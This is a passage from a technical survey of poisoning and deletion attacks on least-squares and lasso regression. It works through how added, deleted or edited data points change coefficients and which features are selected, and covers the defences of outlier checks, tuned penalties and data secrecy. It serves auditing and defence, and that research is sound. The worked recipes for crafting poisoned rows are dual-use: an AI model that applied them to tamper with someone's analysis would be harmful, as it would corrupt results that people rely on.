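| Cash transfers, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, "not bad days total" | 21,881 | 18 | 72 | 21 |

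In the second row the two bounds are equal, so the answer is exactly five. In the other rows they differ by up to a factor of about four, and a cautious tester would use the certified number.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a fast, exact algorithm for a single feature. Deleting a set of points changes the coefficient by the sum of x_j r_j over the deleted points divided by the sum of x_j² over those that remain. To maximize this ratio over sets of k points, the algorithm starts with a guess t for the largest possible ratio and picks the k points with the largest x_j r_j + t·x_j². It then computes the ratio for that set, uses it as the next t, and repeats until the set stops changing. The final set is the global optimum. With a million points and 100,000 deletions, the algorithm took under 200 milliseconds, and it matched exhaustive search in all of the more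 than 10,000 simulations run per design.

They applied it to seven microcredit trials, including the Mexican one. Deleting one point reverses the sign of the effect in two of the trials, and deleting at most 15 reverses it in any of them. In the Mongolian trial, the greedy method made a poor deletion early and could not correct it, because it cannot put a point back.

The method is exact only after the analyst has removed the influence of the other features, and it does not repeat that step after each deletion. A tester with several features should therefore refit the full model without the chosen points before relying on the computed change in the coefficient.

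Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, proved that least squares withstands the removal of any k points if k is a vanishing share of the sample, the points are independent, their distribution has light tails and the features are not close to collinear. Least squares does not withstand the removal of a fixed share of the sample, which fits Broderick and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to losing a fixed percentage persists however large the sample is.

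Broderick and colleagues argue that a weak signal relative to the noise is enough to explain the fragile results in the economics data, even without outliers or a wrong model, but Azar and colleagues attribute the fragile cash-transfer results to extreme responses. The five households in the table's second row had an average consumption of 2,018 pesos, in a sample with a mean of 219 and a standard deviation of 172. The estimated effect was not significant even with them included.

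Azar and colleagues then refitted the data with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. In five of the six cash-transfer regressions, reversing the sign now took two to six times as many deletions, in one case 124 instead of 21. The sixth still took only five. They set the switch from quadratic to linear at one peso, so nearly every household fell in the linear part and the fit was close to one that minimises absolute errors. The coefficient that had taken 21 deletions to reverse also fell from 23.19 to 11.21. It may no longer measure the same thing, since the effect on a typical household need not equal the average effect. Heavy tails probably explain why so few deletions were enough in these data, but the weak signal explains why some small percentage would have been enough even without them.

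Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 paper gives a formal test for whether a set has more influence than chance would produce. The most influential set is by definition an extreme, so they compare it with the distribution of extremes, which they estimate from blocks of the remaining data. In the Boston Housing data, whether the crime rate has a significant effect on house values depends on six of the 506 points, and their influence is excessive under the test (p = 0.001). In a data set on adult incomes, removing the most influential one per cent of records cuts the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.021, but this influence is not excessive under the test. An attacker who had no more influence than those records could therefore change the coefficient by two thirds and still pass the test.

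## Adding data points to change which features the lasso selects

Deng and colleagues add a feature to the lasso's support with an attack simple enough to work out by hand. The attacker picks an unselected feature i and adds k identical rows to the data, each with a 1 in feature i, a 0 in every other feature and a response of 1.

As long as feature i's coefficient is zero, the model predicts 0 for the new rows, whatever the other coefficients are. The rows therefore add the same amount, ½k, to the objective of every fit that leaves feature i out, and the best of those fits is still the clean one. But each new row has a residual of 1, so the inner product of feature i with the residual rises by k. By the entry rule, feature i enters the support as soon as

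k > λ − x_iᵀr,

where r is the clean fit's residual. Suppose λ is 50. A feature whose inner product happens to be 46.5 needs 4 rows. One whose inner product is 0 needs 51, because 50 rows would only bring it level with the threshold. (If the inner product is negative, the attacker sets the response to −1, and its absolute value takes the place of x_iᵀr.) An attacker who wants to add an irrelevant feature and doesn't mind which one should therefore look for the feature that chance has already brought closest to the threshold.

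The new coefficient is tiny, so the predictions hardly change, as in the zinc attack. If feature i does not overlap with the selected ones, its coefficient equals the excess over the threshold divided by ‖x_i‖² + k. With 300 data points and feature values of typical size 1, the four rows above produce a coefficient of about 0.5/304, or 0.0016.

A tester can compute the gap λ − |x_iᵀr| for every unselected feature from a single fit. The smallest gap and the values a row may contain determine how many added rows it takes to change the support. A row with feature value a and response b adds ab to the inner product, so a row with a 3 in both places adds as much as nine rows with a 1 in both places. If the software averages the loss and uses a penalty λ′ of 0.05, each added row also raises the threshold by 0.05, so a row with a 1 in both places narrows the gap by only 0.95.

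Adding the same rows with the opposite response can remove a feature. In the clinic's table, smoking's inner product with the response is 2 and λ is 1. Adding one patient with a smoking value of 1, zeros for the other features and a severity of −1 lowers the inner product to 1, and the lasso drops smoking. Smoking is still excluded with two or three such patients, but with four the lasso selects it again with a negative coefficient.

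### Lucky features and secret data

Deng and colleagues call a feature k-unstable on a data set if the lasso leaves it out but adding some set of k rows would make the lasso select it. A distribution is (k, ε)-unstable if a sample drawn from it has at least one k-unstable feature with probability at least ε. It is (k, ε)-resilient if every set of k rows chosen before the sample is drawn has probability at most ε of changing which features the lasso selects.

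A distribution can be both unstable and resilient. In that case, a data-aware attacker can find the unstable feature in the sample, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess which feature it is. The data-oblivious attacker does no better by choosing the added rows at random than by using the best fixed choice.

Their separation theorem guarantees that such distributions exist. For any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, such as 1 per cent and 99 per cent, there is a regression problem with Gaussian features in which the lasso finds the right support from clean data with high probability. In that problem, a data-aware attacker who adds k rows can change the support with probability at least ε₂, while no data-oblivious attacker who adds k rows can do so with probability above ε₁.

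The proof depends on the irrelevant features being interchangeable. Their inner products with the residual are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The chance that a particular feature's inner product falls within k of the threshold is small and does not depend on the number of features, but with enough features, at least one inner product almost certainly falls in that range.

An oblivious attacker could spread the k rows over many features. The proof shows that this is never better than putting them all on one feature, so the attacker's chance of success is roughly the chance that one feature, picked in advance, happens to be close enough to the threshold for the added rows to push it over. The number of features must also be small enough that none is likely to cross the threshold by chance in the clean data. This condition still allows enough features, because the largest of many Gaussian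 numbers is quite predictable, so λ can be set just above it.

The argument depends on the limit on each row, which the paper states in two ways. The definition of the attack limits a row's ℓ₁ norm to 1, while the definitions of instability and resilience limit its ℓ_∞ norm. The attack rows contain two 1s, so they meet the ℓ_∞ limit but have an ℓ₁ norm of 2 if the response counts. Under the ℓ_∞ limit alone, an oblivious attacker could push every irrelevant feature at once by putting a 1 in each of them in the same row, which would remove most of the advantage of seeing the data. Both halves of the argument work if the ℓ₁ limit applies only to the features and the response may be as large as 1. If the ℓ₁ limit covers the features and response together, the best row has ½ in each place and adds only ¼, so the attacker needs about four times as many rows.

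The theorem proves that some distributions behave this way, but not that a particular data set does, and real features are rarely interchangeable. Deng and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the attacker saw between 0 and 100 per cent of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points, and attacked the feature that looked most unstable in the visible part. They counted how many rows the attacker had to add to bring that feature into the support.

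The synthetic data had 300 points and 500,000 Gaussian features, with λ = 2σ√(n ln d), where σ is the noise level and d the number of features. The oblivious attacker needed far more rows than the fully informed one. For a rough estimate of the gap, suppose σ is 1 and the residual is pure noise. Then λ is about 125, and each feature's inner product with the residual has a standard deviation of √300, about 17. The largest of the 500,000 inner products is typically about 84 in absolute value, so an attacker who can find that feature needs about 42 rows. An attacker who picks a feature blindly does not know which sign to give the response and needs about 126 rows on average.

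Two gene-expression data sets showed similar behaviour. SMK has 187 smokers, with and without lung cancer, and 19,993 genes. TOX has 171 patients and 5,748 genes. The response in TOX is a code from 1 to 4 for four groups of patients, so the regression treats an arbitrary numbering as a quantity. In both data sets, an attacker who saw half the data still could not identify the most unstable gene, which the paper attributes to noise. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature, the number of rows fell faster as the attacker saw more. The images are less noisy, so part of the data is more informative about the rest.

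These results suggest that keeping data secret can be useful. If several hospitals fit a lasso jointly through a cryptographic protocol that lets each see only its own records, a dishonest hospital is nearly a data-oblivious attacker. Deng and colleagues compare the secret draw of the data to the secret randomness that cryptography relies on.

However, keeping the data secret has a limited effect on how many rows an attacker must add. An unselected feature's inner product is never below −λ, so adding more than 2λ rows gets the feature selected, whatever the data are. In the SMK experiment, λ was 9.35, so an attacker could add any unselected gene with 19 rows, without seeing the 187 genuine records.

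### Climbing towards a larger error

Xiao and colleagues study an attacker who wants to raise the model's error by making it rely on the wrong features. No simple formula gives the best point to add, so they start with a rough choice of point and improve it step by step.

The attacker needs to know how the fitted coefficients change when the added point moves a little. Refitting the model for every possible small move would be slow, but the optimality conditions give the answer directly. For the selected features, the inner products with the residual equal λ times the coefficients' signs. If the move is small enough that the support and signs stay the same, the right-hand side is constant. Differentiating with respect to the added point x_c then gives, in a model without an intercept,

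(X̂ᵀX̂) D = (y_c − x_cᵀβ) I − x_cβᵀ,

where X̂ is the poisoned feature matrix restricted to the selected features and D is the matrix of derivatives of β with respect to x_c. These are ordinary linear equations. For ridge regression, the matrix on the left gains a term λI, which dampens the response to the attack.

In an example with one feature, ‖x‖² = 100, the feature's inner product with the response is 110, and λ = 10, so the lasso coefficient is (110 − 10)/100 = 1. The attacker adds a point with response −1 and feature value 0, which initially leaves the coefficient unchanged. The equation gives a derivative of −1/100 with respect to the feature value, so raising that value lowers the coefficient. At a value of 1, the coefficient is 0.98 and the derivative is −0.029. At a value of 5, the coefficient is 0.76. Each step lowers the coefficient more than the last, so the attacker stops moving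 the point only at the limit of the allowed changes.

The full algorithm combines D with the effect of the coefficients on the attacker's objective, which is the lasso's own objective computed on clean data. It moves the added point in the direction that increases the attacker's objective, brings it back inside the permitted range if necessary, refits the model and repeats. With several added points, it adjusts them in turn, cycling through them repeatedly and keeping their labels fixed. If the features are counts, which must be whole numbers, it tries changing the features with the largest derivatives one at a time and keeps the best result.

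This can end at a local maximum, so the damage it finds is a lower limit on what is possible. The derivative also doesn't show which features are about to enter, because an unselected coefficient stays at exactly zero under a small enough move, so its derivative is zero until the feature crosses the threshold. Li and colleagues handle these crossings by smoothing the lasso.

### Measuring how much of a selection survives

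To compare the selected features before and after an attack, Xiao and colleagues use an index from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, originally meant for repeated runs of a selection procedure on different splits of the data. Counting shared features is not enough, because large sets overlap anyway. Any two sets of 100 features out of 114 share at least 86. The index therefore subtracts the overlap expected by chance. For two sets of k features out of d with r in common, that expected overlap is k²/d, and the index is

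(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d).

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two random sets of 30 features out of 114 share 7.9 on average. If two selected sets of that size share 20 features, the index is (20 − 7.9)/(30 − 7.9), or 0.55, and if they share 8 it is about 0. Random sets of 50 features share 21.9 on average, so an overlap of 20 gives an index slightly below zero.

Kuncheva defined the index only for sets of equal size, but an attack can change how many features the lasso selects, so Xiao and colleagues compared the k features with the largest absolute coefficients, for k = 30 and k = 50. This comparison can miss a successful attack. When the lasso selected zinc in the clinic example, zinc had the smallest non-zero coefficient, so the top two features were still age and smoking and the index for k = 2 was still 1. The index can also exaggerate the damage. If the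 lasso selects fewer than k features, features with zero coefficients fill the rest of the list, and the result depends partly on how the software orders them. Even two clean samples rarely give identical selections, so a tester should first compute the index between clean samples.

### The PDF malware test

Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords that mark the parts of a PDF file. The researchers limited each count to 20 and scaled it to between 0 and 1, so that an attacker could not gain unlimited influence over the fit by filling a file with keywords. They drew five training sets of 300 files, each with a test set of 5,000. To each training set they added as many as 75 poisoned files, or 20 per cent of the enlarged set.

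They used the lasso as a classifier, with a response of +1 for malware and −1 for harmless files, and the sign of the prediction decided the class. The errors are therefore the share of files that were misclassified and don't measure how far a numerical prediction, such as a drug dose, would move.

At 20 per cent poisoning, the lasso's error rose from 2 to about 20 per cent, and the errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less harm. Feature selection deteriorated sooner than the error. With less than 5 per cent poisoning (fewer than 16 files), the lasso's choice of features was close to random by Kuncheva's index.

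Ridge regression's ranking of features held up better. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge spreads the weight over more features, so each training point has less influence on the ranking. The lasso did badly despite being known for its robustness. They explain that it reduces the effect of random noise by keeping few features and accepting some bias, but an attacker's points all push in the same direction and add to that bias.

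Two later papers suggest that a prepared defender would do better. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) repeated the attack on the lasso and found that the poisoned point landed on the border of the permitted range, as in the one-feature example above. The attacker had chosen that border arbitrarily, with no basis in the application. The researchers then attacked data on spam, credit approval and votes in the US Congress, mixing two poisoned points with 40 genuine ones. Three of the four standard outlier detectors they tested gave the poisoned points the highest outlier scores in every data set.

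The attacker can respond by keeping poisoned points near the genuine data, but this weakens the attack. On artificial data with 50 points, a single poisoned point cut accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 per cent without an outlier check. When the defender discarded points too far from their nearest neighbour, the best attack that escaped the check cut accuracy only to about 94 per cent. On the real data, nearly all the poisoned points from the modified attack also avoided the highest outlier scores.

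This type of check would not stop the rows that Deng and colleagues add. In standardised data, each added row is average in every feature except one, where it is one standard deviation from average. With many independent features, two genuine points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from an added row, so the added row looks unusually central. A defender would do better to look for repeated rows, or for patients who are average in almost every feature.

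Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) object that Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty λ constant under attack. Analysts usually choose λ from the data, and the best choice changes when the data are poisoned. Their paper, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, models a defender who chooses λ by the error on a small trusted data set and an attacker who plans for that choice. In experiments on logistic regression and neural networks, the chosen penalty rose with the number of poisoned points and reduced the damage. A constant penalty was either too high for clean data or too low to withstand an attack. The defender needs the trusted set because cross-validation on poisoned data also tests the model on poisoned points.

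Their experiments test attacks that raise the error, and the remedy probably does little against an attack that changes only the support. The four rows at the start of this section gave the new feature a coefficient of 0.0016. A coefficient that small would barely change the error on a trusted set, so the defender would have no reason to raise λ.

### When the training data are worth hiding

Xiao and colleagues repeated the PDF attack with an attacker who had never seen the training files and computed the poison from 300 substitute files, and it worked about as well. This attacker is data-oblivious by the definition of Deng and colleagues, who prove that such an attacker can be much weaker than one who has seen the training data. The two experiments differ in several ways.

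| | Deng and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Add any one irrelevant feature | Raise the classification error |
| Points and features | 300 and 500,000 (Gaussian); 187 and 19,993 (SMK) | 300 and 114 |
| Attacker with no training data | Picks a feature without seeing a sample | Computes the attack on 300 substitute files |
| Measure | Rows needed to add the feature | Error, and overlap of the top 30 or 50 features |

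The number of features has little effect on the ratio between the numbers of rows the two attackers need, although the proof requires many features to make a lucky one almost certain. If we repeat the rough calculation for 300 points and 114 features of pure noise, with λ set by the same formula, λ is about 75 and the largest inner product is about 47. The informed attacker then needs about 28 rows and the blind one about 76, compared with 42 and 126 for 500,000 features. So 114 features would be enough for a considerable gap if the keywords were interchangeable.

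The keywords are not interchangeable, because some really are more common in malware. If a standardised feature has a correlation of 0.2 with a residual of standard deviation 1, their inner product is around 60 in any sample of 300, give or take 17. An attacker with a substitute sample can estimate the 60 but not the random deviation from it in the actual sample. When the features are pure noise, the inner product is entirely random deviation, so a substitute sample doesn't help. The MNIST result fits this explanation, since the attacker there gained more from seeing part of the data.

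The attacker's goal also matters. To raise the error, an attacker needs points that pull the fit away from the true relation between keywords and malware, which is the same in both samples. Many different sets of points will do that, but the easiest way to make the lasso select an irrelevant feature depends on a single column of a single sample.

Deng and colleagues do prove a gap between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers who want to raise a classifier's error. With control of a share ε of the data, a data-aware attacker can raise the error by an amount proportional to ε, while a data-oblivious one can raise it by at most a multiple of ε². However, the theorem assumes that the true boundary between the classes is random and that the oblivious attacker must commit to an attack before it is drawn, so this attacker knows neither the sample nor the distribution. Someone with 300 substitute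 files could estimate the boundary, so the theorem does not contradict the PDF result.

Secrecy is therefore a reasonable defence when researchers search thousands of similar features for a few relevant ones, as in genetics, but it offers little protection to a malware detector whose attackers can collect their own files.

An analyst with plenty of data may be able to get the protection of secrecy even when the attacker sees all the data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that if a method withstands data-oblivious attackers on n points, it also withstands data-aware ones when the analyst collects a much larger sample and runs the method on n points drawn from it at random. The attacker may see the whole sample but cannot know which points the analyst will use, and a feature that correlates with the response by chance in the full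 sample may not do so in those n points.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data does not give much more robustness than public data. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' theorem, which compares the two attackers on the same number of points without subsampling. The sample size that guarantees the equivalence grows with n⁴, which is 8.1 billion for n = 300, before a further factor for the number of changes the attacker can make to each point. The true requirement may be much lower, but it is still large for some tasks, such as estimating how many different values a distribution covers when the attacker can delete points. Against a data-aware attacker, this task takes roughly the square of the number of points needed against an oblivious one, or 90,000 instead of 300.

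## Altering responses and features to change which features the lasso selects

Some attackers can edit existing records instead of adding new ones. If the columns are orthonormal, changing the lasso's support requires moving a feature's inner product with the response across the threshold λ. Suppose λ is 1. The lasso selects a feature whose inner product is 1.3, giving it a coefficient of 0.3, and leaves out a feature whose inner product is 0.8. The attacker must lower the first inner product by at least 0.3 to remove that feature, or raise the second by more than 0.2 to add the other.

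Subtracting 0.3 times the first column from the responses lowers their inner product with that column to 1, and the lasso drops the feature. The column has length 1, so this change has an ℓ₂ length of 0.3. Adding slightly more than 0.2 times the second column makes the lasso select the second feature. The two changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is about √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36.

An auditor should compute this distance from the threshold first, because no attack on the responses with a smaller ℓ₂ budget can change which features the lasso selects.

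### The distance when columns overlap

Feature columns in real data are correlated, but the calculation is still short. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, wanted confidence intervals that stay valid after the lasso has chosen the features. They proved that the response vectors for which the lasso selects a given set of features, with given coefficient signs, form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. On each face, either an unselected feature reaches the threshold for selection or a selected feature's coefficient reaches zero. The distance from a response vector to a flat face has a simple formula.

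Let A be (XᵀX)⁻¹ computed from the selected columns only, and let x_i⊥ be the residual from regressing column x_i on those columns. As before, r is the lasso's residual.

| Change to the support | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| Add feature i by altering the responses | (λ − \|x_iᵀr\|) / ‖x_i⊥‖ |
| Remove feature j by altering the responses | \|β_j\| / √A_jj |
| Add feature i by altering its own column | (λ − \|x_iᵀr\|) / ‖r‖ |

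The smallest value in the first two rows, across all features, is the length of the shortest change to the responses that alters the support. For a particular feature, the formula is exact only if no other feature crosses its own threshold first. Under a different norm, only the denominator changes. For example, if the budget limits how much any single response can change, the denominator in the first row is the sum of the absolute entries of x_i⊥ instead of its length.

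These distances are easy to compare with random measurement error. If each response has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors move the responses by about σ in any one direction, however many data points there are. A feature whose distance is below σ could easily switch between selected and unselected if someone repeated the measurements, while a feature whose distance is ten times σ almost certainly would not.

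The distances tend to be short when columns overlap. Suppose two columns of length 1 have an inner product of 0.99, the lasso with λ = 1 has selected only the first, and the residual is orthogonal to the part of the second that the first doesn't explain. The second column's inner product with the residual is then 0.99, just below the 1 needed for selection, so a change of length 0.07 to the responses is enough to add it. If the lasso has instead selected both, removing one with a coefficient of 0.3 takes a change of length 0.04, compared with 0.3 for orthonormal columns. Neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum carry almost the same information, so the exact list of selected wavelengths means little even without an attacker.

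The last row of the table works because an unselected column has no effect on the fit, so the attacker can edit it without changing the residual until the feature crosses the threshold. In the clinic's table from the first section, the residual has length 1.62 and zinc is 0.2 below the threshold, so a change of just over 0.12 to the zinc column would be enough. But the table records zinc deficiency as yes or no, so the zinc seller would have to flip an entry. Of the four possible flips, only recording patient 4 as not deficient gets zinc selected, by raising the inner product from 0.8 to 1.4.

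### Turning the lasso into something differentiable

Li and colleagues give their attacker a more ambitious aim than crossing a threshold. As the first section mentioned, the attacker lists coefficients to suppress, to promote and to hold still. The attack minimises

½ Σ s_i β̂_i² − ½ Σ e_i β̂_i² + ½ Σ m_i (β̂_i − β_i)²,

where the first sum runs over the coefficients to suppress, the second over those to promote and the third over those to hold. The weights s, e and m are positive, β is the clean fit and β̂ is the fit to the altered data. The responses and the features have separate budgets, as before.

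The problem is bi-level, since β̂ is itself the solution to a lasso problem, and it is NP-hard in general. Li and colleagues look for a good attack by following the gradient. This is difficult because a lasso coefficient has a kink, and therefore no derivative, at the point where its feature enters the support.

To remove the kinks, Li and colleagues first rewrite the lasso. Each coefficient gets a companion variable u_i, and the fit minimises

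½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ u_i, subject to −u_i ≤ β_i ≤ u_i.

The best u_i is always |β_i|, so this is the same lasso with the absolute values moved into constraints. They then replace the constraints with a logarithmic barrier, an extra term −μ Σ log(u_i² − β_i²) that grows without limit as β_i approaches u_i or −u_i. Here μ sets the strength of the barrier, and as it shrinks towards zero the solution approaches the ordinary lasso. (Li and colleagues write 1/(2t) for μ and let t grow.)

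The new optimality condition is x_iᵀr = λβ_i/u_i. In the ordinary lasso, the right-hand side jumps from −λ to λ as β_i passes through zero, but here it changes gradually. Differentiating the conditions gives the effect of the responses on the coefficients,

∂β/∂y = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries d_i = 2μ/(u_i² + β_i²). Least squares has the same formula without D. The features have a similar one. If the attacker changes the entry in row k and column l, the coefficients change at the rate

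(XᵀX + D)⁻¹(r_k e_l − β_l z_k),

where z_k is row k of the feature matrix, written as a column, and e_l is a vector with a 1 in position l and zeros elsewhere.

The rest of the attack is projected gradient descent, much like Xiao and colleagues' method for added points. But here the attacker refits the smoothed lasso at each step, adjusts every response and feature value at once, and moves only part of the way towards the nearest point inside the budget. This search can also end at a local optimum.

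### Why the smoothing has to stay

The smoothing matters most for features that the lasso leaves out. As the barrier weakens, u_i approaches |β_i| for a selected feature, so d_i is about μ/β_i² and tends to zero. For an unselected feature, u_i and β_i both approach zero, so d_i grows without limit and makes the coefficient insensitive to the data. If the unselected feature's inner product with the residual is zero, d_i is exactly λ²/(2μ).

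The clinic's columns are orthonormal, so its zinc coefficient rises at a rate of 1/(1 + d) as someone adds the zinc column to the responses. This rate is the coefficient's sensitivity.

| Barrier strength μ | Smoothed zinc coefficient | d | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 41 | 0.02 |
| 0 (ordinary lasso) | 0 | infinite | 0 |

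The gradient of −½β̂² is, up to sign, the coefficient times its sensitivity, and both factors shrink to zero as μ does. Their product is 0.08 at μ = 0.1 and 0.0001 at μ = 0.001. In the ordinary lasso it is zero, so the gradient gives no indication that zinc is close to entering the model. The attack can bring in a feature whose lasso coefficient is zero only because the smoothed fit gives that coefficient a small non-zero value. The sign of that value also shows which threshold is nearer.

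Statisticians found the same gap when studying outliers. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, computed how an infinitesimal amount of contamination affects each lasso coefficient. With a single feature, the effect is zero whenever the coefficient is zero. A tester who relied on such derivatives would wrongly conclude that unselected features are safe from attack.

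The smoothing is unnecessary for features already in the support. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) gives the lasso's exact derivative with respect to λ, which requires inverting only a matrix with one row and column per selected feature. The derivative with respect to the data has the same structure. Li and colleagues' formula reduces to it when d is zero for the selected features and infinite for the others, and Xiao and colleagues' attack with added points uses the same restriction to selected features. An attacker who wants to bring in a new feature could also avoid smoothing by increasing |x_iᵀr| directly, because that quantity changes with the data even while the coefficient is zero.

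In the smoothed fit, almost every coefficient is non-zero, so the ordinary lasso may still leave out a feature that the attack has promoted. The tester should refit the altered data with the ordinary lasso before counting any feature as selected.

### Groups of features

Analysts often want features to enter or leave together, such as the several columns that encode one categorical variable. The group lasso replaces the sum of absolute coefficients with λ Σ ‖β_g‖₂, where β_g is the vector of coefficients in group g. The entry rule changes to match, and a group stays out as long as ‖X_gᵀr‖₂ is at most λ, where X_g contains the group's columns. (Many versions also weight each group by its size.)

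A group can therefore enter the model when none of its members could enter alone. With orthonormal columns and λ = 1, two features with inner products of 0.6 and 0.7 have a combined length of 0.92. The attacker needs to add only 0.08 in the right direction to select both, whereas the ordinary lasso would require 0.3 to select just the one nearer the threshold. Large groups of weak features are vulnerable to this attack because many small inner products can combine to a length just below the threshold.

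The formulas for flat faces do not carry over exactly to the group lasso. *Approximate Post-Selective Inference for Regression with the Group LASSO* (2020) shows that the responses for which the group lasso selects a group do not form polyhedra. In the paper's two-feature illustration, they lie outside a ball. The distance to the boundary is still easy to compute when the columns are orthonormal, as above, but in general an auditor has to find the nearest point on a curved surface.

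The sparse group lasso uses both penalties, λ₁ Σ |β_i| and λ₂ Σ ‖β_g‖₂, so it selects groups and also features within them. To test a group for entry, we shrink each inner product towards zero by λ₁, and the group enters if the length of the resulting vector exceeds λ₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, inner products of 0.8 and 0.7 shrink to 0.3 and 0.2, a vector of length 0.36, so the group stays out. Inner products of 1.2 and 0.4 shrink to 0.7 and 0, so the group enters with only its first feature selected.

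Li and colleagues extend their attack to the group lasso and the sparse group lasso. For the group lasso, the rewriting works as before if u bounds the length of a group's coefficient vector instead of the absolute value of a single coefficient. The sparse group lasso uses both kinds of bound. The attacker's objective and the descent do not change.

### Are the changes small?

In an earlier conference paper on the same attack, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Feature Selection Using LASSO*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) conclude that small changes to the responses or features make a huge difference to which features are selected. The budgets in the experiments are hard to describe as small.

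The synthetic data had 30 points and 50 features, with every feature value drawn from a standard normal distribution. Ten randomly chosen features had nonzero true coefficients, also standard normal, and the noise had a variance of 0.1. The attacker picked one coefficient at random to promote and another to suppress, and tried to keep the other 48 unchanged. With an ℓ₂ budget of 5 for changing the responses, the attack succeeded at both and left the others almost unchanged.

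The noise vector in such data has an expected length of about √(30 × 0.1), or 1.7, and the attacker's budget is about three times that. The responses have a length of about 17, so the attacker could change them by over a quarter of their length. Even an attack no longer than the noise would be powerful, because random noise spreads over 30 directions. An attacker who put the same length into a single direction would have √30, or about 5.5, times the noise's typical effect there.

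Li and colleagues also compared norms with η held at 5. The attacker's objective (lower is better for the attacker) reached 0.0095 under the ℓ₁ norm, −0.42 under ℓ₂ and −2.88 under ℓ_∞. Under ℓ_∞, the attacker could move every response by 5, while the responses have a standard deviation of about 3.2. The total change could have a length of 27, which is longer than the response vector, so the attacker could practically choose the responses.

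The ℓ₂ result is close to what simple arithmetic gives. Only the promoted coefficient contributes a negative term to the objective, so a value of −0.42 means that this coefficient reached at least 0.92 in absolute value. If an attacker adds b times a selected feature's column to the responses, with b of the same sign as the feature's coefficient, that coefficient changes by b and the rest of the fit stays the same. Columns here have a length of about 5.5, so a budget of 5 allows a change of about 0.91. The match is partly luck, since column lengths vary and the coefficient need not have started at zero. But it suggests that the budget is large because the objective rewards a large coefficient, which requires a large change to the responses, even though a feature needs only a non-zero coefficient to join the support.

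In a third experiment, the attacker had an ℓ₁ budget of 5 and could use it on the responses, on the features or, with 5 for each, on both. The objective was 0.0095 when the attacker altered the responses, −0.097 for the features and −0.23 for both. Li and colleagues infer that altering features seems more efficient. The difference is greater than they suggest when the change is measured relative to the size of the data. A change of 5 is 7 per cent of the summed absolute values of the 30 responses (about 74), but only 0.4 per cent of the sum for the 1,500 feature values (about 1,200). This is the only synthetic experiment in which the attacker's change looks small.

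### Gasoline, antennas and climate

Li and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts the octane rating of gasoline from its near-infrared spectrum. R Documentation's *Octane numbers and NIR spectra of gasoline* lists 60 samples in the data, measured at 401 wavelengths from 900 to 1,700 nm. Li and colleagues trained the lasso on 80 per cent of the samples, with λ chosen by cross-validation, and it predicted the other 12 with an R² of 0.979. The attacker had a budget of 5 for the responses and 5 for the features. The attack suppressed two important coefficients (at 1,206 and 1,224 nm), held two others and promoted the remaining 397. Two coefficients that had been zero became large, and the test R² fell to 0.694.

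Whether a budget of 5 is small here depends on the norm, which the paper does not state. NIR-Quimiometría's *"R": PLS Regression (Gasoline)* (2012) reports that predicting the average for every sample gives a typical error of 1.54 octane points, and that a simple three-component calibration model reduces it to 0.26. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the attacker could shift all 48 training ratings by 0.72 points each, nearly three times the calibration error. Under ℓ_∞, each rating could move by 5 points, more than three times the error from predicting the average. Only ℓ₁ would keep the average shift below the calibration error, at no more than 0.10 points.

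The attack would also be easy to notice for anyone with a few clean samples, because R² falls from 0.979 to 0.694, which means the typical prediction error nearly quadruples. The attack holds two coefficients still, but this does not hide it, because it promotes 397 others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' objection to a fixed λ also applies here.

In direction finding, an array of antennas or microphones records a wave, and the lasso estimates the direction it came from. Each candidate direction is a feature, and the support is the set of directions that signals arrive from. The readings are complex numbers, so each direction has a real and an imaginary coefficient that belong together, which suits the group lasso. An attacker who changes the support can hide a transmitter or make one appear in the wrong place. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could change each reading by 1.5,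 which is 15 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. That is a large change, although someone who broadcasts a strong interfering signal might achieve it.

The climate experiment did less visible damage. Climate records suit the sparse group lasso because each location supplies several measurements, some of them irrelevant. The attack lowered r² from 0.55 to 0.37, which raises the typical error by about 18 per cent. A change of that size could pass for a difference between periods, particularly in a model that explained only about half of the variation to begin with. (The paper dates its 720 monthly records to 1984–2007. That period has only 288 months, so the starting year is probably a misprint for 1948.)

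Small changes nevertheless do alter the support in the synthetic data, as the distance formula shows. The λ that Li and colleagues used is 1 in the present scaling, so every unselected feature is at most 1 away from a threshold. If the lasso selects 20 features, the part of an unselected column that those 20 cannot reproduce has a length of about √10, so a change of about 0.3 to the responses is enough to add or remove some feature. Spread over 30 responses, that is about 0.06 each, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.32. An attack on the support alone would therefore need only about a sixteenth of their budget.

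However, a feature that has just crossed the threshold has a tiny coefficient, as zinc did. *LASSO reloaded* (2022) proves that, under a condition that also makes the solution unique, the lasso's coefficients are locally Lipschitz in the responses, meaning that a small change to the responses changes the coefficients by at most a fixed multiple of its size. An analyst who requires a minimum coefficient size therefore forces the attacker to make larger changes.

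### Later attacks on sparse regression

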